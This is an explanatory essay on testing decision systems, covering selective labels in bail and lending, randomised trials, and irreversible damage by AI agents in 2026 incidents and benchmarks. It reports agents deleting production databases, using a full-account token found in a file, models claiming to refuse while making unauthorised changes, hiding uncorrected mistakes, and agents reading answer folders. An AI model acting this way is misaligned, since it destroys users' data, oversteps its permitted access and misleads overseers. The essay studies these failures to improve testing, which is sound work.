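The hospital in the coma case records an outcome, but with selective labels there may be no useful outcome at all. Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 665 of them repay, so it sees a success rate of 95%. If 240 of the 300 people it refused would also have repaid, only 725 of its 1,000 decisions were right, or 72.5%. The bank can't calculate that second figure because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

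Bail decisions have the same problem. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016–2020 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Only 0.01% of those denied bail failed to appear, which makes the defendants judges trusted least look the most reliable, but the rest appeared because they were brought from jail.

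The researchers trained models with five ways of handling defendants who had stayed in jail:

- assume that all of them would have appeared
- assume that none of them would have appeared
- leave them out
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants

No data can confirm any of these assumptions about detained defendants. The choice of assumption changed the models' predictions considerably, sometimes more than switching to a different type of model did, but it hardly affected their scores on cases with known outcomes. Every combination of assumption and model type scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero is no better than chance. A court that looked only at released defendants would therefore have almost no basis for choosing between a model that treats every detained person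 as likely to abscond and one that treats them all as reliable.

The problem gets worse if the model also changes people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who deploys a model, sees a population that has already responded to it, and learns outcomes only for those who score above the cutoff. Retraining on the accepted cases, the obvious approach, can mislead because the model has influenced both who is accepted and how they turn out. For example, a bank could learn from a small group of borrowers whose defaults its own interest rates had caused.

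### Contraction

In bail cases, differences between judges can make up for some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduces a method called contraction, which uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers without guessing what detained people would have done.

Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to a lenient judge and another 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 56 fail to appear. To test the model at the strict judge's release rate, the researcher

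1. takes the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known
2. ranks them by the model's predicted risk
3. removes the 200 with the highest risk, as if the model had detained them
4. counts how many of the remaining 700 failed to appear.

If the answer is 42, the model would have led to 14 fewer missed appearances than the strict judge while detaining the same number of people.

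The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, which random assignment ensures on average. The judges also have to differ in leniency, because if the lenient judge had released only 720 people, the model would have had almost no decisions to make. The method can't test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

Contraction also assumes that the model would have detained the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. But the judge may have noticed something in court that wasn't in the data, such as a defendant's threat to flee. The 42 missed appearances therefore reflect the judge's decisions as well as the model's. If the model had decided alone, it might have released some of those 100, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

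*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and reports that earlier studies used it to show that algorithms could outperform some judges. Selective labels also affect research on how judges use a model's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops methods for estimating accuracy despite the missing outcomes, and finds that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. So a model's accuracy may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

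Neither method helps with cases that every judge refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard statistical corrections require everyone to have some chance of acceptance, which is rarely realistic. One proposed solution is to assume that experts are right when they consistently refuse a type of case. This is reasonable when their agreement reflects knowledge, but if they share a prejudice, it adds that prejudice to the training data.

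### What each test can detect

A hospital or bank that can still change how it makes decisions has better options than reanalysing old records.

| Test | Harm it can reveal | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, where the model predicts but nobody acts on it | None directly, only poor predictions | Anything caused by acting on the predictions |
| Randomised trial of deployment | Worse outcomes where staff use the model | Rare harm, or harm that appears after the trial |
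| Permanent holdout decided without the model | Harm that develops after the launch | Mistakes that the old process makes too |
| Random exploration, where a few refused cases are accepted | Wrongful refusals | Harm to people whom the system accepts anyway |
| Simulation of long-run effects | Foreseeable harm, before it affects anyone | Any effect that the modeller left out |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. The hospital randomly chooses which clinicians can use the model, then compares outcomes for all patients of the two groups of clinicians. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive under the old policy and 40% under the model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need almost 400 patients in each arm if the hospital randomised patients individually. Randomising clinicians would require more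 patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

Trials are much less suited to detecting rare harm. If a model doubled the rate of a fatal error from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the hospital would need about 23,500 patients in each arm to detect the increase. Comparing outcomes before and after the launch is cheaper, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

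Randomising individual cases can give a misleading result when a person makes the final decision. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that a judge's decision in one case can depend on whether other cases came with a prediction. A trial that shows every judge predictions for half of their cases may therefore underestimate the effect of showing predictions for all of them. Randomising the judges as well avoids this.

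A holdout is a randomly chosen group that continues to be treated without the model after the trial ends. For example, a hospital could always have clinicians treat a random 5% of patients without it. If outcomes in that group start to look better than those of other patients, the model may be doing harm. The holdout also supplies data that the model hasn't influenced, but only if the two groups' records are kept separate, which didn't happen in the Los Angeles policing trial.

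A holdout doesn't solve selective labels if the old process refused the same people as the model. The bank has to explore by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose its model predicts that 40% of refused applicants would default. The bank approves 200 of them at random, and 30 default, or 15%. The true rate is probably between 10% and 20%, so the model greatly overestimated the risk. The bank has lost money on 30 loans, but lending only to its usual applicants could not have revealed this error.

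Exploration would also have revealed the radiotherapy model's harm. If the centre had continued treating a random tenth of patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have seen them survive at about twice the rate of the others. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions are changing outcomes, and a hospital could use them to decide when it needs this kind of check.

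### Two field tests and a trial of bail scores

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a shadow run of a model that predicts who will become homeless. In September 2022 the researchers listed the 100 people with the highest predicted risk, while officials continued to award rental assistance as before. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, close to the roughly 20% the researchers expected. With only 100 people, the true rate could be from about 15% to 31%.

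Of the 100, 12 received rental assistance under the existing process, and the researchers calculate that the model would have directed help to 17 people that process missed. The run shows that the model can find people at risk, but it can't show how many of them would have kept their homes with assistance, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out. The help the 12 people received may also have prevented some of the outcomes the model predicted.

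*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) presents a trial design for a model that predicts who will return to jail. A mental health centre randomly divides people into those eligible for extra outreach and those who receive only the usual kind. It then offers the extra outreach to eligible people at several levels of predicted risk, not only the highest. This lets researchers learn who benefits most, who, as the radiotherapy example shows, may not be the people with the best or worst prognosis.

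An accurate model may still have no effect. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large randomised field trial in which judges received risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in bail decisions. The scores had little impact on who went to jail before trial. No one could have predicted this from a shadow run or an accuracy score, because it depended on what judges did with the risk scores.

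### Simulating the effects on borrowers

A trial that lasts a year won't detect damage to people's finances that takes five years to develop. Simulation can look further ahead, if the modeller knows roughly how decisions affect people. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated what lending rules do to borrowers' credit scores. They used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, and assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score while defaulting subtracts 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

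75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A borrower's score is expected to rise only if p, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. Among borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying, the average score falls by 15 points. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money only when p is above 80%.

| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected result | Borrower's expected score |
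|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Profit | Rises |
| 67% to 80% | Loss | Rises |
| Below 67% | Loss | Falls |

The researchers compared three lending rules. A bank that only maximised profit lent to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so its loans raised scores on average. The second rule required the bank to lend to the same share of Black and white applicants, which led it to make so many loans to Black applicants who were unlikely to repay that Black applicants' average score fell. The third rule required equal approval rates for Black and white applicants who would repay, and it had about the same effect on Black borrowers' scores as maximising profit.

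An auditor who checked only for equal approval rates would have passed the one rule that lowered Black borrowers' average score. But when the bank lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, it lent more cautiously and none of the rules lowered the average. Liu and colleagues also show that equal approval rates are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness.

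The simulation covers a single round of lending, so it doesn't show how errors accumulate over many years. It also assumes that refusing a loan leaves the applicant's score unchanged. That is roughly true of the score, but someone who can't borrow to repair a car may lose a job. A bank that relied on this simulation would see the harm of excessive lending more clearly than the harm of lending too little.

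*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses data that the bank collects about applicants, such as their savings rate two years after a decision, instead of assuming a formula that links decisions to later effects. By the time the bank has this data, however, its existing system has already affected those applicants.

### Is it wrong to randomise irreversible decisions?

If a hospital tosses a coin to decide which patients keep their radiotherapy, some of those who lose it will die earlier as a result. Any better policy that comes from the test will help only future patients. On this view, the case against randomising is strongest for the errors that most need testing.

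But launching the model without a trial exposes more people to the same risk. If a health service used the radiotherapy model for 10,000 patients, half of them with fast-growing tumours, about 1,000 more people would die within six months. In a trial with 400 patients in each arm, the model would cause about 40 extra deaths before the hospital discovered the harm. This comparison assumes the service would otherwise have launched the model. If it would have kept treating everyone, the trial would cause about 40 deaths that would not have happened without it.

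A trial is also hard to justify when doctors already know the answer. In the example, they had evidence that radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so they didn't need to withhold it from anyone to find out. They mistakenly asked who would live longest instead of who would benefit from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate the effect of a treatment. These models require either large trials of the treatment itself or observational data that record everything relevant to both the treatment decision and the outcome.

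Randomising is easier to defend when there isn't enough help for everyone. The mental health centre couldn't offer extra outreach to everyone who might need it, so a lottery took nothing away from those who missed out. A hospital introducing a model ward by ward can likewise choose the order of the wards at random.

Randomising only towards the decision that is easier to reverse also reduces the danger. A hospital can continue life support for some patients for whom the model recommends withdrawing it, because doctors can still withdraw it later, but it should not withdraw life support at random from patients whom it would otherwise keep alive. Even so, a borrower approved at random may still default and end up worse off, and a defendant released at random may hurt someone who never agreed to take part. A bank or court can limit exploration to people just below its cutoff, but then it learns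 nothing about people far below the cutoff.

Where nobody can justify randomising decisions, the missing outcomes remain unknown. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges see information that isn't in the data, researchers can sometimes give only a range for how well an algorithm performs. For the bank that approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, the share of correct decisions could be anywhere from 66.5%, if all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, to 96.5%, if all of them would have defaulted.

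## How are AI agents tested for damage they cannot undo?

To test an AI agent, a tester can give it a copy of a database, let it work, and compare the database before and after. The tester can then repeat the test with a fresh copy, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient twice to find out what difference a model made. In 2026, several people discovered what their agents could destroy only after the agents had deleted live data.

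### Three deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April (AI Incident Database, *PocketOS*), an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes. When its login details didn't work, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the production database.

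Railway published its own report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token, a kind of password for programs, in a file on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the account. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion request sent directly to the programming interface (API) took effect immediately.

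In a post reproduced on Readwise, Crane wrote that Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. But Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Its chief executive restored the data about two days after the deletion, within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

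Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer sent the same kind of request and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. antjanlaban's post about the loss, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone looked for an off-site copy. Crane's post, by contrast, had millions of views.

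Engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database in February, as he recounts under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that keeps a list of the cloud resources it manages. Grigorev had left the list on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates. He stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

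Grigorev then copied the old list to the new computer. That list included the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent replaced the current list with the old one, then ran a command that deletes everything on the list. Two and a half years of students' homework and projects disappeared, along with the automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

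Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a worse outcome in July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

Some reported deletions by AI agents did not involve an agent. In October, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

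### The agent's error, its access and the backups

In the two best-documented cases, the agent made a mistake, had enough access for the mistake to cause a large deletion, and also deleted the obvious backups.

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's error | Deleted a volume without checking whether the live system used it | Swapped in an old list of resources and deleted everything on it |
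| Access | A token for the whole account, found in a file | Permission to run commands that delete live systems |
| Ordinary backups | Out of the customer's reach after the deletion | Deleted along with the database |
| What saved the data | The hosting company's off-site copy | A copy that only AWS staff could see |

The agent's wrong guess could have produced only an error message if the PocketOS token had been limited to the staging environment, and Crane could have cancelled the deletion if Railway had delayed it by 48 hours. Each side had a commercial reason to emphasize the other's role. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions, while Crane called it indefensible that one request could destroy a live database. Both descriptions are accurate, but the agent was also at fault for deleting something nobody had asked it to delete.

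Grigorev mostly blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) quotes him as admitting that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent". He also let the final command run after the agent announced it, because deleting the duplicates with the program that had created them seemed logical.

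Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours too. That would have protected PocketOS, but the delay covers only deletions of whole volumes, so it doesn't help when an agent empties a table inside a running database. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. Before February he had assumed his backups would work but had never fully tested them.

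### Running the same task many times

Khurdi's AgentRelBench test measures how often agents do this kind of damage in a simulated company. Incident reports can't show this, because nobody records all the runs in which an agent deletes nothing. The test's 20 tasks involve customer service and IT records, and every run starts with a fresh copy of the same database. A program then compares the final database with the starting one row by row and looks for changes that the task didn't permit. No AI model is used in the scoring. Khurdi carried out 2,128 runs with nine models from six families.

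Most of the evidence on leading models comes from a task in which an agent should reopen an incident but leave a change request alone, because the Change Advisory Board hasn't authorised the change. Seven models, including at least one from every family, altered something they shouldn't have.

If a model does damage with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test misses the fault with a probability of 27/32, or 84%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

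n = ln(0.05)/ln(27/32) ≈ 17.6,

which means 18 runs. The table gives the same calculation for all seven models.

| Model | Runs with damage | Chance that one run misses it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 of 16 | 25% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 63% | 7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4 of 16 | 75% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% | 23 |
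| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |

A company that tested Opus 4.6 four times on this task would see nothing go wrong slightly more than half the time. It might then deploy the model and find that about one attempt in six goes wrong.

The rates are uncertain. With only 32 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5% to 33%, so a tester could need anywhere from eight to about 55 runs. Qwen3-32B did damage in three of eight pilot runs but only one of 16 later runs.

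In Khurdi's August 2026 study, stronger models did damage on fewer tasks. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, did damage on seven of the 20 tasks, and Opus 4.6 on only one, despite 224 runs in total. Khurdi warns that the models also differ in their training, so capability may not be the reason. Opus 4.6 was no longer a leading model when the study appeared, and the study can't show how often newer models do such damage. If the pattern holds, better models will cause less damage, but testers will need more runs to find what remains.

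No model did damage in every run of any task. If one had, a single test would have been enough to find it. But Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would be fairly frequent without being certain, which makes intermittent damage more likely to appear. Three models that Khurdi had not used while developing the tasks did damage in only five combinations of model and task. None of the five had damage in every run, but a sample that small is compatible with damage occurring in every run for up to 45% of such combinations.

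The small number also affects the estimate of how often one test misses damage. The average was 80% for 13 combinations involving the models used in development, and 57.5% for the five involving new models. Khurdi had decided in advance that a reliable estimate would need at least eight combinations, so the second figure is only descriptive, but it is less biased because Khurdi had adjusted the tasks using the development models. Both figures cover only combinations already known to cause damage, so neither is the chance that a test misses damage on a randomly chosen task.

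### Why the tester has to inspect the database

Llama-3.3-70B caused damage in 12 runs of the change request task. In each one, it wrote that it was refusing to make the change but made it anyway. A grader who read only the agent's messages would have recorded all 12 runs as safe refusals.

Khurdi expected false refusals to be the study's main finding and specified beforehand what would count against that. Models other than Llama rarely produced them. Only one of the 16 damaging runs by gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 included a refusal, and none of Opus 4.6's five did. False refusals may therefore be peculiar to Llama models, but a tester who reads only the messages can't tell which models produce them.

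Checking whether the agent reached its goal can also miss damage. AgentRelBench builds on an existing set of tasks that comes with automatic checks. For the change request task, these checks test whether the incident is open again and whether the request is still at the same stage. The three new models did damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of those runs, they left the stage alone but edited other text, such as the description, the implementation plan or the notes, and all 18 passed the original checks.

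Those 18 runs also show how broad Khurdi's definition of damage is, since an unwanted edit to a description is much less serious than starting an unauthorised change. The clearest irreversible damage came from a different task, in which Mistral-Small-24B was supposed to relink records of service deadlines. In nine of 16 runs, the agent deleted a record outside the task and had no tool to restore it.

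The severity grades are also crude. Each tool has a fixed grade, and a run gets the grade of its worst change, however many records the run affects. In one run, Mistral-Small-24B reassigned 189 customer cases that it should have left alone, but the run counts as low severity because reassigning a single case does. Khurdi kept this rule because there was no defensible way to weigh many small changes against one large one, and inventing a formula after seeing the results would have been worse. A report can avoid the problem by giving the number of affected records next to the grade.

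### Can an agent repair a mistake?

An agent that notices and fixes its mistake may do little harm. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this kind of recovery in November. Most earlier tests of recovery inserted an artificial fault that the agent could easily notice, such as a tool that stops working. Real mistakes often produce no warning. For example, if an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success.

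Dokme and colleagues therefore collected mistakes that agents had made on their own. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted 487 simulated tasks. Some involved customer service, some were scripted series of requests to change an application's data, and the rest used personal apps. From the 4,568 runs, the researchers selected 129 mistakes and saved the state immediately after each one. Twelve models then took over from those states.

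Before testing any agents, the researchers checked whether each of the 129 mistakes could be fixed. They fixed 57 on the saved state, proved from the software's code that no available operation could produce the right result for 15, and couldn't settle the other 57. This check lets them avoid penalizing an agent for failing to do the impossible, and no model corrected any of the 15.

"Impossible" here means impossible with the agent's tools. The PocketOS deletion would have counted as impossible to fix because the agent had no command that could restore the volume, even though Railway's staff could restore it.

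Each model started from each saved state four times, with more help each time. For a complete recovery, the model had to correct the mistake, leave other protected data alone and finish the original task. If the task had a simulated user, the model also had to tell the user about the mistake and make no false claims.

| | No help | Told that a mistake occurred | Told which action it was | Given a repair plan |
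|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1-sol: mistake corrected | 21% | 21% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| All 12 models: mistake corrected | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| All 12 models: complete recovery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 by a wide margin. The researchers tested it on only 75 of the 129 mistakes, because they ran only the open-weight models on the personal apps. Of those 75, 38 had no known fix, so its 27% understates how well it did on mistakes that clearly could be fixed. On the other 37, it recovered completely 54% of the time with a repair plan. It also ran at a low reasoning-effort setting and might have done better at a higher one.

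Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, did almost nothing to help them fix it. They needed someone to explain what the action had changed and how to reverse it. An alarm that only detects errors is therefore of limited use. A company would also need a repair procedure for the agent, or a person who can work one out.

Models sometimes finished a task without fixing the original mistake. In the personal apps, they completed the task in 84 runs but left the mistake in place in 40 of them, including some where a duplicate payment remained. A test that scored only task completion would have counted all 84 as successes. In customer service tasks, by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B with a repair plan corrected ten mistakes but never completed what the user had asked for.

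Models also differed in how often they told the user about a mistake. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol disclosed customer service mistakes that had a known fix in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a repair plan, several models disclosed mistakes more often but were no better at fixing them. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, acknowledged the mistake in 61% of its runs and corrected none. Disclosure is still better than silence because a user who knows about a mistake can ask someone else to fix it before other people rely on the wrong record.

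In the tasks with scripted requests, the model corrected the mistake at some point in 84 runs with a repair plan, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. A test that ended at the repair would have missed these reversals.

The researchers also followed 30 of the recorded runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself. Even an agent with perfect self-correction would have been too late in those runs, and only preventing the action would have helped. In 14 others, the mistake could still be fixed at the end of the run.

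The 129 mistakes can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong, because the researchers chose them to cover different kinds of error. Most models were also given mistakes that another model had made, and they might respond differently to their own. Each model was run only once on each mistake with each kind of help. Averages over many mistakes are still informative, but Khurdi's results are a good reason not to trust any single result.

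### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Aviation and nuclear engineers assess how often a part fails separately from how bad the failure is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the same idea to agents. They propose twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give similar results
- robustness, or whether the agent copes with failing tools and reworded requests
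- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds
- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does

Researchers ran 14 models five times on each task in two existing tests, one of general assistants and one of customer service. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* extends the results to models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were more accurate than their predecessors, but on the general assistant test they were no more reliable.

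The tracker also corrects one of the formulas. The consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task is now

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. The original version divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller, so every task with mixed results scored zero after rounding up from a negative number.

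The consistency score is the same for success rates of p and 1 − p, so an agent that fails every time, for example by deleting the wrong record in every run, gets a perfect score of 1. This is deliberate, because predictable failures are easier to plan around, but it means that a high consistency score doesn't show that an agent is safe.

Rabanser and colleagues give every safety violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent's safety score is 1 minus the product of its probability of a violation and the average severity of its violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 10% of tasks and one that commits a severe violation (1) in 2.5% of tasks therefore both score 0.975. If the minor violations are refunds that are a few cents off and the severe ones are deleted customer accounts, hardly anyone would consider the agents equally safe.

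Rabanser and colleagues report frequency and severity separately and leave safety out of the overall reliability score, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. Two agents on the tracker illustrate a drawback of this approach.

| | Ranked second for reliability | Ranked third for reliability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Tasks without a violation | 94% | 99% |
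| Harm score (1 is best) | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The agent with the higher overall reliability score breaks the rules more often and does more harm when it does. The other agent is probably the better choice for issuing refunds, but the one-point difference in accuracy between them is little indication of how much safer it is.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have given warning of several well-known failures. In one, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Their claim seems optimistic, because five runs would miss a fault as frequent as Opus 4.6's about 43% of the time, and customer service tasks may not reveal what an agent does with a company's servers. The method also depends partly on the kind of grading that Khurdi avoided, since an AI model judges the violations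 from records of each run.

The Princeton researchers also had to repair the test of general assistants. The correct answers were in a folder that the agents could open, and some agents visited websites that hosted copies of the answers.

### What a good test looks like now

Suppose a company tests a customer-accounts agent on 60 typical tasks. Unknown to the company, the agent does damage in 16% of its runs of one task, as often as Opus 4.6 did. Running every task once gives the company a 16% chance of seeing the damage. Running every task 18 times raises this to 95% but takes 1,080 runs. The company needs fewer runs if it repeats many times only the tasks in which the agent can delete records or send money, and runs those that only read data a few times.

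After each run, the company should compare the whole database with the starting copy, including parts the task doesn't mention. It should also record everything that leaves the system, because the database may not show an email sent to the wrong client. The results of 1,000 runs might look like this.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Task completed | 930 |
| Change that the task did not permit | 12 |
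| – restorable with the agent's own tools | 7 |
| – restorable only by an administrator | 4 |
| – not restorable by anyone | 1 |
| Unpermitted change that the agent reported | 5 |
| Unpermitted change that the agent repaired | 3 |

A score of 93% would leave out everything below the first row. The last two rows would also be based on only 12 cases, far too few to judge how well the agent recovers. To measure recovery, the company can start the agent in states where something has already gone wrong, as Dokme and colleagues did. Some of those states should be impossible to repair, because the company also needs to know whether the agent stops and tells someone or, as Abdelwahab observes of agents in general, keeps going and makes things worse.

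The test environment should also resemble the real one, including its untidy parts. When Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Railway does test its own agent, which must show users any destructive change before carrying it out. But Crane was using a different agent, which sent its request straight to the API with a token that someone had left in a file. A test on a computer without that token could have run thousands of times without finding the problem.

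## When should a system wait, ask a person or decline to act?

Suppose an agency's software flags a benefit claim as fraudulent, and 90% of such flags are right. Whether the agency should stop the payment depends on how much it gains from a right decision and how much harm a wrong one does. Say stopping a fraudulent claim counts as 100, stopping a genuine one as −500 because the family falls behind on its rent, and leaving the claim alone as zero.

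### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that the flag is right, G the gain if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Stopping the payment has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L/(L + G).

With these numbers the threshold is 500/600, or 83%. A flag that is right 90% of the time exceeds it, and acting on the flag is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. If a mistake lost as much as a success gained, the threshold would be 50%. If it lost 99 times as much, the threshold would be 99%. An organisation that uses the same confidence cutoff for every kind of decision will therefore act too readily on some and not readily enough on others.

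The formula needs a realistic p. If only 80% of the flags are right, stopping payments loses 20 per case on average. The result also depends on whose losses L includes. An agency that counts only the 20 it spends on processing a refund, and leaves out the family's missed rent, gets a threshold of 17%, so almost any suspicion will seem to justify stopping the money.

### The value of waiting

The agency can also keep paying while someone checks the claim. Suppose the check costs 10 and always shows whether the claim is fraudulent. The agency then stops only the fraudulent claims, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, twice as much as acting now.

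The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general argument for waiting in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will learn more about the area's value later, preserving it now lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to develop it. Someone who compares only today's expected benefits will therefore develop too readily, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value of preservation quasi-option value.

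In the fraud example, an agency that expected to learn nothing more would stop the payment and get 40. A free check would raise that to 90, so the quasi-option value is 50. This equals (1 − p)L, the expected loss that the check prevents, and is well above the check's cost of 10.

The result changes if the agency can fully repair a wrong stop for 20. Acting now is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, and waiting is still worth 80. The check would prevent an expected loss of only 2, so it isn't worth 10.

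The same reasoning gives a range of probabilities in which checking is worthwhile. If the agency would otherwise stop the payment, the check saves (1 − p)L on average. If the agency would otherwise leave the claim alone, the check gains pG on average. Checking is worthwhile when the smaller of these amounts is more than the check costs.

| Best choice | If a wrong stop costs 500 | If a wrong stop costs 20 |
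|---|---:|---:|
| Leave the claim alone | p below 10% | p below 10% |
| Check first | 10% to 98% | 10% to 50% |
| Stop the payment at once | p above 98% | p above 50% |

Waiting has this value only if it brings new information. If an agency leaves a flagged claim in a queue for three months and then decides on the same evidence, it has gained nothing from the delay.

### When delay does the damage

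Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis waits for the laboratory result before giving antibiotics, the patient might suffer brain damage in the meantime. In the example, waiting reduces the gain, G. If G falls from 100 to 50 during the check, waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35, less than the 40 from acting now. Waiting is better only if G stays above about 56.

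This is a good objection to telling systems to do nothing when in doubt, but a weaker one to quasi-option value. The doctor can stop the antibiotics tomorrow if the test is negative, but nobody can reverse the brain damage, so acting here keeps more options open. When both choices are irreversible, the doctor can only compare the expected losses.

What happens during the wait also matters. The UK tax authority suspended Child Benefit and then asked parents for proof of residence, so the parents went without the money while it waited for information. If it had kept paying, it would have risked a few weeks of overpayments to people who had emigrated.

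### Penalties for closing off options

An agent that learns by trial and error needs some reason to avoid irreversible actions that its designers didn't think to prohibit. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), among the earlier work on recovery that Waghmare and Sufi cite. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to

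d = average over all states s of max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0).

Here c is the current state and b is a baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't, so the penalty counts the states that the agent could have reached but no longer can.

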